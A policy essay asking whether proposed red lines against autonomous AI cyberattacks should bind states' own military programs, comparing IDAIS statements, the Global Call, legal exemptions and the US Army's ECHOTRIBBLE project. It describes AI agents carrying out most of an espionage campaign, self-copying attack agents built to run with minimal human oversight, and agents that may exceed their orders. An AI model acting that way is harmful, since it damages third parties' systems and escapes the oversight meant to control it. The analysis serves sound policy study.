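# Should red lines against autonomous AI cyberattacks bind states' own military programs?

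## What the red-line statements prohibit and whom they bind

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a red line is a prohibition on an AI capability, behavior or use that should hold under all circumstances. Since 2024, scientists from China and the West have proposed red lines against autonomous cyberattacks, in which an AI system chooses and carries out most steps of an attack on computer systems without a human approving each one. Their statements rarely specify whether the prohibition applies to governments. It could cover state programs, meaning hacking by armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors, or it could be a developers-only line, which binds only the companies that build or supply AI. Armed forces, including US Army Cyber Command, are also developing systems for autonomous cyberattacks, so a developers-only line would leave out some of the best-resourced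 attackers.

State programs carry out both offensive cyber operations and cyber espionage. An offensive operation disrupts, damages or manipulates another party's systems, for example by cutting a city's power. Espionage copies information in secret and leaves the systems running. The break-in can look the same in both cases, so the difference may show only in what the intruder does afterwards.

Autonomy comes in degrees, which national AI safety and security institutes measure by the length of the cyber tasks a model can finish without human intervention. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) reports that this length was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026. The late-2025 estimate was eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a red line against "autonomous" attacks covers more systems every few months even if its wording stays the same.

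A ban can also apply at different stages. A ban on a capability forbids anyone to build a system that could carry out the attack. A ban on a use leaves the system legal but forbids aiming it at certain targets, such as a hospital. A ban on release allows a company or an army to build and keep the system, but not to publish it or release it onto open networks.

Who answers for a violation depends on whether a red line restricts how AI is used or how it behaves. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, use lines limit the people who deploy and operate AI, while behavior lines apply to the design of the system, which must never cross them "even if explicitly instructed to do so", and developers have to prove in advance that it won't. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly distinguishes use lines, which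 typically work through penalties after the fact, from behavior lines, which can also take the form of design requirements. An army that launches an attack is a user, so a use line is the obvious way to bind it. A behavior line could bind it more tightly, because the system would refuse to attack even on a general's order. But that works only if the same design rules apply to systems the army builds or orders for itself.

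### The Beijing line and its enforcement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of mainly Chinese and Western scientists that end in joint statements. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the March meeting in Beijing, contains five red lines. Its one-sentence red line on cyberattacks is that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that result in serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

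The red line on power-seeking restricts conduct: the scientists wrote that no system "should take actions" to increase its influence unduly. On cyberattacks they wrote "able to", so a system crosses that line by having the skill, whether or not anyone ever orders an attack. The organizers' account of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, likewise describes the proposal as prohibiting the *development* of such systems.

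Taken literally, the red line on cyberattacks covers any AI system, including an army's attack agent, because it does not distinguish between owners. The red line on self-replication allows for "explicit human approval and assistance", but the cyberattack line does not, so a minister's approval would not exempt a military system. It also covers systems that defenders would like to have for testing, such as one that can break into a hospital's network unaided. The harm threshold is loose because the scientists gave no figure for "serious" losses and did not explain what counts as equivalent to them.

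The enforcement plan has a narrower reach. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, domestic regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of IDAIS, described the lines in a report carried by Today in the Markets as ones that governments "should impose in the development and deployment of AI". A military laboratory is also a developer, strictly speaking, and the statement does not exempt it. But an army has no product that could be barred from foreign markets, and the statement contains no procedure for giving a domestic regulator access to its own country's intelligence service.

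Six months later, IDAIS participants met in Venice to work on this enforcement problem, according to the organizers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024) is more specific about who must prove safety. Under it, frontier developers must show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. For the most capable models, developers would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community, for independent auditors to examine.

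The Venice statement describes states mainly as supervisors and mentions checks on other states only tentatively. It calls for verification research that would let governments test the claims of developers "and potentially other states". It adds that methods may "in the future" show whether another state follows its safety framework and declares its large training runs. Both of these checks could miss a military hacking tool already in service.

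The participants also urged states to treat AI safety as a field of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". One could read this as leaving out military hacking, which is among the clearest examples of such competition. But in the same statement they called for a long-term international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, with no exception for models that governments own. The Venice text can therefore be read as binding only developers, but it doesn't have to be read that way.

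### "Uncontrolled release" in the Global Call

The French Center for AI Safety and two partner organizations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on September 22, 2025, eighteen months after Beijing. The call is a few paragraphs long and has no line on cyberattacks. It urges governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 that would hold "all advanced AI providers" to shared thresholds. "Provider" is a commercial term that suits a company selling access to a model, but it only loosely describes an army that builds an agent for its own use.

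In the questions and answers on the campaign's website, the organizers sort the candidate red lines into uses (how people and organizations may employ AI) and behaviors (what AI systems can do). Nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons are under uses, and those lines clearly concern armed forces, since nobody else has nuclear launch authority to delegate. Cyberattacks are under behaviors, alongside self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction. AFP's launch-day report, carried by SpaceDaily, omitted this distinction and described red lines simply as internationally agreed bans on uses.

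The organizers have since expanded the cyber entry. Computerworld's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quoted the original as "prohibiting the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", and CoinGeek paraphrased it in nearly the same words within days of the launch. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure endangers the public, such as power, water, hospitals and financial networks.

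The entry is oddly placed under behaviors, because releasing an agent is something a person or an organization does, and the heading above it is "cyber malicious *use*". A true behavior line would require a system to refuse an attack on a power grid no matter who gave the order. This entry covers only "uncontrolled" release, so it does not apply to an army that keeps control of its agent and aims it at a grid, at least on the most natural reading.

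By mid-2026 the entry had grown to include, "at minimum", mass social engineering by novices to steal credentials, discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch, and "autonomous full kill-chain attacks against hardened critical infrastructure targets". A kill chain is the whole sequence of an attack, from scouting the target to causing the damage. The last item covers an army's attack on a grid if it stands on its own, but not if it only illustrates what an uncontrolled release might lead to, and the grammar allows both readings. The same page also proposes an international body that could verify AI systems "from any company or country", which is hard to reconcile with a line that binds only companies.

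None of this wording should be given too much weight, because the campaign has said on its website since the launch that it "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the organizers' launch post, repeats the note. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organizer, later said that naming a specific line in the text would probably have been suicidal for the project, and that even the core team was unsure how to word the lines. One route he suggested was to harmonize the thresholds that companies have already set for themselves, which start from each company's own duties. Under OpenAI's threshold, for instance, the company would halt development of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

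A follow-up workshop in December 2025 did not close the gap. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes the discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries. On cyber, they considered a ban on deploying models that can pass hidden messages and strict limits on outside models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure, neither of which would stop anyone from launching an attack. The red lines in the separate session on military AI dealt with lethal weapons and nuclear launch. Participants foresaw governments citing national security to escape red lines, but they raised this elsewhere in the discussion, as an obstacle to limits on runaway AI.

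### Who counts as a non-state actor

When IDAIS met in London in April 2026, AI systems were acquiring the skills that the Beijing participants had wanted no system to have. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains their statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The statement is about proliferation and does not use the phrase "red line". The signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" and put hospitals, water supplies and power grids at risk.

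In that sentence, "state-level" describes how dangerous the capabilities are. The signatories did not object to states having them, and the measures they recommended would not restrict them. They recommended that developers verify users' identities and give vetted defenders early access. They also recommended that governments protect infrastructure, build up their own capacity to evaluate models, and agree with developers on thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The compact would be firmer than anything in the Global Call's cyber entry, but it would govern when a model is released to the public.

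In the half of the statement on biology, the scientists asked that government-funded defensive research avoid "advancing offensive capabilities as a byproduct". They attached no such condition to cyber defense. The signatories didn't explain the difference, but it may be that a treaty already bans biological weapons for states, while none bans offensive cyber operations.

The scope of the cyber half therefore depends on who counts as a non-state actor, and the English and Chinese versions define the term differently. The English footnote covers "individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote covers organized groups or individuals acting without government authorization.

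The difference between the English and Chinese footnotes doesn't matter for a gang of extortionists, but it matters a lot for a private company that hacks on behalf of an intelligence agency. The English footnote can include the company, if its work amounts to misuse, because it is a non-governmental entity. The Chinese footnote leaves it out because it has authorization. An officer who sells access to an army's tools on the side is clearly a non-state actor under the Chinese footnote, but it is doubtful whether the English one includes him. There is no sign that the drafters intended these differences, and the English text is the original. Still, such contractors exist. Lawfare describes a paper that warns of "organizational loss of control" in state hacking and gives as an example i-Soon, one of China's loosely supervised contractors. It may be hard to establish afterwards what a government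 had authorized such a firm to do.

### Four attacks, four texts

The table applies the wording of each text to four hypothetical cases in which an AI agent acts autonomously: a criminal's agent shuts down a hospital, an army's agent disables a power grid, a spy agency's agent copies files and touches nothing else, and a military agent spreads beyond its target into other countries' networks. For the Global Call, the table uses the cyber entry as it stood in September 2025.

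| Attack | IDAIS-Beijing | IDAIS-Venice | Global Call | IDAIS-London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, hospital | Yes | Yes, through the developer | Yes, if someone let the agent loose | Yes, the central case |
| Army, power grid | Yes, but with no practical enforcement | Unclear if the army built the agent | Probably not | No |
| Spy agency, files only | Agent probably yes, operation probably no | Same as Beijing, through the developer | Probably not | No |
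| Military agent that spreads | Yes, perhaps under two lines | Same as Beijing, through the developer | Yes | No, unless criminals obtain the agent |

Even in the hospital case, it can be unclear whom the Global Call binds. Its entry applies to whoever released the agent, but if the criminal tricked a model that a company runs on its own servers, it is debatable whether anyone released one.

A ban on capability would prohibit some espionage tools that a ban on use would allow. Copying files seldom causes losses on the scale that the Beijing scientists had in mind, though stealing trade secrets might. But an agent that can get into a guarded network by itself can often do damage once inside, and the words "should be able to" rule out that ability even if it is never used. A spy agency could therefore violate the Beijing red line by owning such an agent, even if it only used it to read files.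 Few governments would accept that, which is a reason to doubt that a capability ban could ever bind states as written.

Of the state cases, the spreading agent is the one the texts come closest to agreeing on. It falls under both the Beijing line on self-replication and the one on cyberattacks, although the army might argue that it had approved the copying in advance. It also fits "uncontrolled release" almost exactly. The Global Call's examples include a ban on systems that nobody can shut down once they escape human control, with no exception for militaries. Lawfare notes that malware written by AI can behave in ways its operators do not understand, so the problem may be growing.

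### Who signed

Several of these statements share signatories. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang founded IDAIS and signed the Global Call. They also signed the London statement, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the Global Call and, as Futurism reported, the Venice statement.

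The Global Call's signatories include security practitioners as well as scientists. The launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Audrey Tang, whom the campaign's website lists as Taiwan's cyber ambassador. It also quotes Ahmet Üzümcü on the common interest in preventing "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity". Üzümcü formerly headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices a treaty that binds states and their armies. None of the three took a position on state hacking by signing, and the campaign warns that its questions and answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

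## The case for leaving military and intelligence programs outside

The public argument for exempting armed forces from an AI red line on cyberattacks comes mostly from practitioners and governments writing about state hacking in general, often without mentioning the red-line statements. Their combined argument is roughly that states already answer to international law, and that a state that gave up offensive cyber operations would only weaken itself because its rivals would not do the same. They also argue that defending networks and deterring attacks take the same tools as attacking, and that soldiers and intelligence officers answer to a chain of command, which criminals do not. If all of that is right, a red line that binds only developers is a sensible design.

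### Rules that states already answer to

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states and allows self-defense against an armed attack. In war, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to keep incidental civilian harm proportionate to the military gain. Governments have agreed at the UN that international law applies in cyberspace, and these rules are the same whether a person or an AI agent issues the commands.

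In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN added eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. In *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls that agreement the high point of UN cyber negotiations. Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its service to the public.

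This norm covers a case that the Global Call's cyber entry probably misses, in which an army keeps control of its AI agent and uses it to cut a city's power. So the claim that states already have rules has some merit. But because the norm refers to existing obligations, it forbids little that the law did not already forbid, and in wartime a power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target. The norm also includes the word "intentionally", so it does not cover an agent that reaches a hospital by accident. And it restricts only what states do, while the Beijing scientists wanted no AI system to be capable of such attacks.

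The eleven UN norms do not cover espionage. Lewis writes that UN negotiators routinely exclude it because it is politically difficult, and that the major cyber powers wanted to limit discussion of spying and cyberwar. States accept espionage in practice, and international law has no general ban on it. Leaving it out made agreement possible, but it also means that a government whose agent copies another state's files does not break any of the norms merely by spying.

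The norms for cyberspace covered offensive operations only in general terms. Russia and China opposed direct references to the law of armed conflict because they said these would legitimize conflict in cyberspace. According to Lewis, some Western powers were not unhappy with the impasse because it preserved their freedom of action. States also prefer to decide case by case what counts as a use of force in cyberspace. Lewis describes violations of sovereignty there as routine, and says the norms are a product of their time and do not address AI.

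*Cyberwar's New Frontier*, a summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) of a *Foreign Affairs* essay by its researchers Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, describes autonomous cyber agents as a new category of threat that existing legal and policy frameworks were not designed to address. That seems too strong for the UN Charter, whose rule on force applies regardless of the technology, but it fits the rules on how states develop and test their tools. The main one is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. A panel described in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* discussed this duty for AI-enabled cyber operations. Private companies develop most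 of the technology, so an army's reviewers usually have to judge the behavior of a model that someone else trained.

### Rivals will not stop

Lewis writes that "no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations," and estimates that perhaps fifty countries have the capability. A 2015 deal between the United States and China shows how hard restraint can be even on a narrower subject. The two countries promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, while implicitly leaving each other free to spy for national security. According to Lewis, the deal collapsed within months, partly because the two governments disagreed about what national security justified and partly because Beijing could not or would not control private hackers.

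*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* similarly forecasts that international efforts on AI will have limited impact while the main AI cyber powers are unwilling or unlikely to accept meaningful constraints. The resistance comes from within the West as well as from its rivals. In the UN talks that ended in 2025, the European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize emerging AI threats, but the United States and Israel opposed discussing them in depth, arguing that these threats were outside the group's mandate.

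All this makes it very unlikely that states will give up hacking, but it is weaker evidence against a narrow red line. A state that agreed not to let AI agents attack hospitals on their own could still spy and run offensive operations with people approving the steps. The fact that no power will renounce offensive operations justifies exempting states entirely only if autonomy is so valuable that a state without it would lose to one that has it, even if only certain targets were off limits. The speed of autonomous attacks may turn out to be that valuable, but nothing in Lewis's commentary establishes this, and he does not conclude that states should be exempt. He thinks there is no room for new UN norms now, but he wants states to start discussing offensive operations and espionage anyway.

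### The same tools for defense and deterrence

Defenders need agents that can break into networks to test them, and the Beijing wording would prohibit those agents too. This is a good argument against banning the capability for anyone, including states.

The need for speed is a weaker argument for exempting states from a ban on use. Roberto Baldoni, who formerly led Italy's national cybersecurity agency, argues in *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) that machine-speed attacks require a defense of comparable speed. He lists blocking connections, revoking credentials, isolating systems and redirecting traffic as defensive moves. He writes that governments should authorize limited categories of these in advance, but that entering the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country is different and needs a government's authorization. Most of the actions that must be taken in milliseconds are therefore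 on networks the defender already controls, so a red line against autonomous attacks on other people's systems would not prohibit them.

Theo Bearman, an IAPS researcher and former British official who worked on AI regulation, argues for going on the offensive in Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, published in August 2026. That month a presidential memorandum had directed the creation of a program in which private companies would hack foreign criminal groups under US government control. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, and Bearman expects the administration to be open to them. He reasons that adversaries "will not wait to weaponize AI-cyber capabilities", that the US government is unlikely to do nothing, and that the United States can take a leading position if it acts responsibly.

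Bearman attaches eight safeguards to this position:

- Operators test each system on realistic simulated networks before use.
- Senior officials certify that a system is fit for the job, political leaders certify that using it is appropriate, and committees of Congress receive the decision and the reasons.
- Monitoring runs in real time.
- Operators can constrain an agent or shut it down.
- Tamper-proof logs record what it did.
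- The target list includes only groups where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
- Companies face stronger penalties for negligence or breach of contract.
- Operations that exceed their limits trigger stricter reporting, including to Congress.

Bearman wrote these limits for the contractor program, not for the armed forces at large, though most of them would suit a military unit equally well. They are also limits on a state program, and a government that adopted them would have conceded that its autonomous attacks need rules beyond the Charter and the law of armed conflict. Bearman's position differs from a red line in that the limits are national and adjustable, and rivals cannot confirm them. A Chinese general deciding how to respond to an American agent would have to take the shutdown switch on trust.

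Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put deterrence at the center of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state on course to dominate others through superintelligent AI would threaten their survival, so rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals could begin with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally to physical strikes on the data centers.

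If that is how peace between AI powers will hold, a red line that took away states' ability to sabotage each other would remove the deterrent. A ban on autonomous attacks alone would do less damage to the strategy, because human operators can also plant faults in a training run. Limits on targets would conflict with the strategy more. A power plant beside a data center may also supply a town, so a rule that protected power supplies against all AI attacks would remove one of the strategy's options for escalation.

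The strategy also fits awkwardly with Bearman's argument. Both would leave states free to hack, but in pursuit of different balances of power. Mutual deterrence works only if China can sabotage American projects as reliably as the United States can sabotage Chinese ones. An American lead in cyber operations large enough to protect American data centers would weaken the standoff that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on.

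Hendrycks later signed the Global Call. The two positions are formally compatible, since the call itself has no red line on cyberattacks. His signature therefore doesn't show whether he would want such a line to bind state programs.

### Command and accountability

A soldier who attacks a network acts on orders and can be court-martialed for exceeding them. The state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do. The Pentagon must also notify the defense committees of Congress in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Ransomware gangs are not subject to comparable oversight. This difference explains why the London signatories could worry about non-state actors gaining "state-level" capabilities without objecting to the states that have them.

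In the United States, however, the boundary between state and private attackers is moving. *Partners or Provocateurs?* (2025), by Sezaneh Seymour and Brandon Wales, describes US officials reconsidering the long-standing policy that only the government conducts offensive cyber operations. The August 2026 memorandum put part of that change into effect. Baldoni welcomes it because every operation will need written government approval, so that companies supply the capability "while authority and accountability remain public". Bearman warns that if intelligence agencies can't clearly show that a foreign group is connected to its government, companies may treat it as a criminal target. A state's loosely supervised contractors could become targets because the evidence of their connection was poor.

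Autonomy also strains accountability. Written approval can name a target and set limits, but the agent chooses the route. If it damages a third party's network on the way, the commander answers for a step that no person chose. Commanders already answer for their subordinates' mistakes, so the principle still applies. But an officer can ask a subordinate what happened and expect to change how the whole unit behaves, and it is less clear how well either works with an agent. AI developers have already had accidents with their own agents, so this is a practical problem.

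### Exemptions already in law

Legislators have mostly sided with the defenders of an exemption. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a contractor. A system that also has civilian uses stays within the Act. The Act's preamble names offensive cyber capabilities as one of the risks of general-purpose models, but the Act does not cover an agent with those same capabilities if it is only for military use.

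The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, treats defense and intelligence differently. It exempts national defense without conditions, stating that such matters "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. For activities that protect national security interests, including intelligence work, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention, on the understanding that it acts consistently with international law, including human rights law, and respects its democratic institutions.

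China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI have a similar effect without needing a special military clause. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and leave out organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. An army's hacking agent is not offered to the public, so it falls outside the measures.

The clearest American example is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The 2023 text's list of exclusions begins with "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities." Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) quoted almost the same wording from the original version and linked it to the Pentagon's wish to respond quickly to computer threats. The directive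 therefore covers a drone that picks its own targets but not malware that does the same, though the law of armed conflict still applies to both. An update was pending in July 2026, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to tighten its terms.

### ECHOTRIBBLE and the general's account

Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, is developing a system called ECHOTRIBBLE that would use this latitude. Sam Biddle of The Intercept revealed its details in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026), using documents that the command had circulated to potential contractors. The agents would "autonomously navigate infrastructures", identify targets and neutralize them, which could mean disabling a threat temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. According to a question-and-answer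 document, the main focus is offensive missions.

Much of this is also on the public website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the project with the command's technology center. In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026), Ana-Maria Stanciuc found a requirement there that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no connection to outside networks. In one example from the slides, the software starts on a single laptop, detects the devices around it and produces a version of itself for each, whether Apple or Windows. If it worked, it would be the kind of self-copying agent that the Beijing scientists would allow only with explicit human approval. Companies sent in 65 white papers, five of which were presented in October, and the assessors chose one on October 8. According to the slides, a prototype was planned for around November 23.

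The command's chief, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, describes present practice very differently. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. At an Army conference on October 12, a week before Biddle's article, he said that all work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" for now. Riley Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) reports those remarks and describes the procedure behind them. Staff watch an agent perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether it may do a task unsupervised.

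Both accounts can be true, because Eubank was describing what agents do today and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents describe what a future tool must be able to do. The board links the two by deciding when supervision can end, so the human in the loop is a stage in the command's plans rather than a fixed limit. Eubank has also given the reason for moving past that stage, which is that an agent took two days to finish work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. But that work was analysis, so it doesn't show how well an agent would attack.

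Most of what the command has shown publicly is defensive. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes a task force that has mapped out an entire protection team of agents. After a wargame, Eubank told reporters that the biggest lesson was the need to "determine risk acceptance" in using agents. Breaking Defense took this to mean that fast attacks may force the military to let agents make high-stakes decisions. But David DiMolfetta reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) that officials had previewed a wider strategy emphasizing offensive operations and AI.

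It is unknown how the Army would keep ECHOTRIBBLE from causing unintended damage. The command did not respond when The Intercept asked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). A board like the one Eubank describes could be a serious safeguard, but nobody outside the command can tell what the board would require of this project.

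### What is known about China, Russia and the United Kingdom

The public evidence on China and Russia is mostly about attacks and very little about policy. Bearman cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a China-linked group had used its model Claude for espionage with minimal human input, which would meet the definition of an autonomous cyberattack used here. He also cites an AI-assisted attack on Taiwan, announced in August 2026, whose suspected perpetrators had links to China. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team detected malware called LameHug, attributed to the Russian-backed group APT28. The malware used a language model to generate commands after it had entered a system, which is a smaller step than letting the model run the attack. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* includes the case among its examples of Russian operations.

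These cases support the claim that rivals are already using AI to hack. They provide little evidence of whether China or Russia is building anything like ECHOTRIBBLE, or of what either government requires of its operators. Procurement records and generals' speeches make the American program unusually visible, so they don't show that the United States is ahead or less restrained.

The United Kingdom has published more about how it controls cyber operations than about the tools it uses. Its National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence staff, states in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. The document also describes ministerial approval and parliamentary scrutiny. It was published before AI agents could carry out most of an attack, and its principles do not specify how much an agent may decide alone.

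### The NSA and the cryptography pause

By December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI research into weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects online communication. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that Google was asked too and cites two unnamed sources for the claim that all three companies had paused. Jim VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), however, says it was unclear whether every company had complied. The Reuters sources also said the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings, but Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements.

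This is close to a developers-only line in practice, although it concerns research, not attacks. It restrains companies at the request of a state agency that also conducts espionage. Neither Reuters nor VandeHei reported whether the agency limits its own similar research, and the request isn't evidence either way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the government's authority over such research, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue".

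Critics of the pause raise the same objection that defenders of state hacking raise against red lines. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that American ones could not. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The agency made its request anyway, partly because of a fear, VandeHei reports, that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If that fear is sound, restraint can keep useful research from a rival even when the rival has promised nothing in return.

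## The case for binding states as well as companies

If a red line binds only developers, state programs could defeat it in four ways. States may carry out the same attacks that companies have to prevent, and their tools may leak. Their AI agents may exceed their orders, and fast attacks of uncertain origin may push a crisis toward war. State attacks and leaked tools were problems long before AI, so they are reasons to restrain state hacking in general. Agents that exceed their orders and rapid escalation have more to do with autonomy itself, so they have to be the main justification for a red line that doesn't restrict ordinary hacking.

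### States as attackers

The best-documented autonomous campaign so far appears to have been a government's, although the scientists who met in London in 2026 worried mainly about non-state actors. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' systems, and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. According to Anthropic's account, published that November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

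People still made the main decisions. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes them as supervisors who chose the targets, reviewed what the agent found and approved further actions. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore the AI's share of the labor, and we can infer little from it about who made which decisions. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second (Fortune, 2025), so almost any count of steps would give it a large share.

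Some experts doubt even that much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports suspicions that Anthropic had inflated the AI's role and played down the human one. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, points out that Anthropic was describing the power of a tool it sells, and that security researchers criticized its report for omitting the technical details others would need to check it. The agents relied almost entirely on known, open-source tools and sometimes made up credentials. Kevin Beaumont, a veteran security researcher, thought existing defenses would catch such tools and that the operational impact "should likely be zero".

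These doubts concern how well the campaign worked and how much of it the AI ran. They matter less for the argument about states, which depends only on a government being willing to hand most of an operation to an AI agent. A government might well be willing even if the results were mediocre. The interest is not limited to China. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for disruption as well as defense.

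Company safeguards can work against attackers who rent their models. Anthropic noticed the group because it was using Anthropic's service, then banned the accounts, notified victims, and built new classifiers, which are automated filters that flag similar attacks. This required no treaty with China, and no treaty would have worked as quickly. But such safeguards don't help against a government that runs an openly available model on its own servers, where no company is watching, or one that commissions a model without the usual restrictions. A red line that binds only developers would probably push state hackers toward those options.

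The campaign is also an awkward example for a red line on destructive attacks, because it was espionage and the victims would have had the same complaint about human hackers. Autonomy adds scale. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, a 2026 article by IAPS researchers, cites Jon Bateman's analysis that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the invasion as technical resources ran out. A shortage of skilled people has limited how much damage states can do, and AI agents could remove that limit.

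### Leaked tools

EternalBlue was attack code that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. According to former officials, the NSA developed it and used it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. The public still does not know how the group got it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

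On May 12, 2017, malware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts, according to the National Audit Office, and the government later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft of the code to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen.

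NotPetya followed six weeks later. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Not all of that damage was due to EternalBlue, because NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to spread to patched computers.

The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. So in both cases, one state's tool ended up with another state. A red line that bound only developers would not have applied to the agency that lost the code or the governments that used it. A red line on autonomous attacks might not have covered the original code, EternalBlue, either, because it was not autonomous.

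The weights of a leading AI model, the numbers that store what it has learned, are harder to copy unnoticed than EternalBlue was, and fewer thieves could use them. They can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more and need expensive chips to run, whereas EternalBlue was small and ran on ordinary computers. But an AI agent also needs scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work. Scaffolding is small, and a thief could attach it to an openly available model. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers built their own scaffolding, mostly from parts that anyone could buy or download.

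Military use can also leave a copy of the model on an enemy's computer, a risk that does not arise when the model runs in a company's data center. An agent that has to work inside a network with no outside connection, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, must carry its model with it. *When AI Runs the Operations* describes "agentic implants", small models or scaffolding installed on a compromised machine to make decisions there. Such a model would be much weaker than the leading ones, but the defender could study it and perhaps reuse it.

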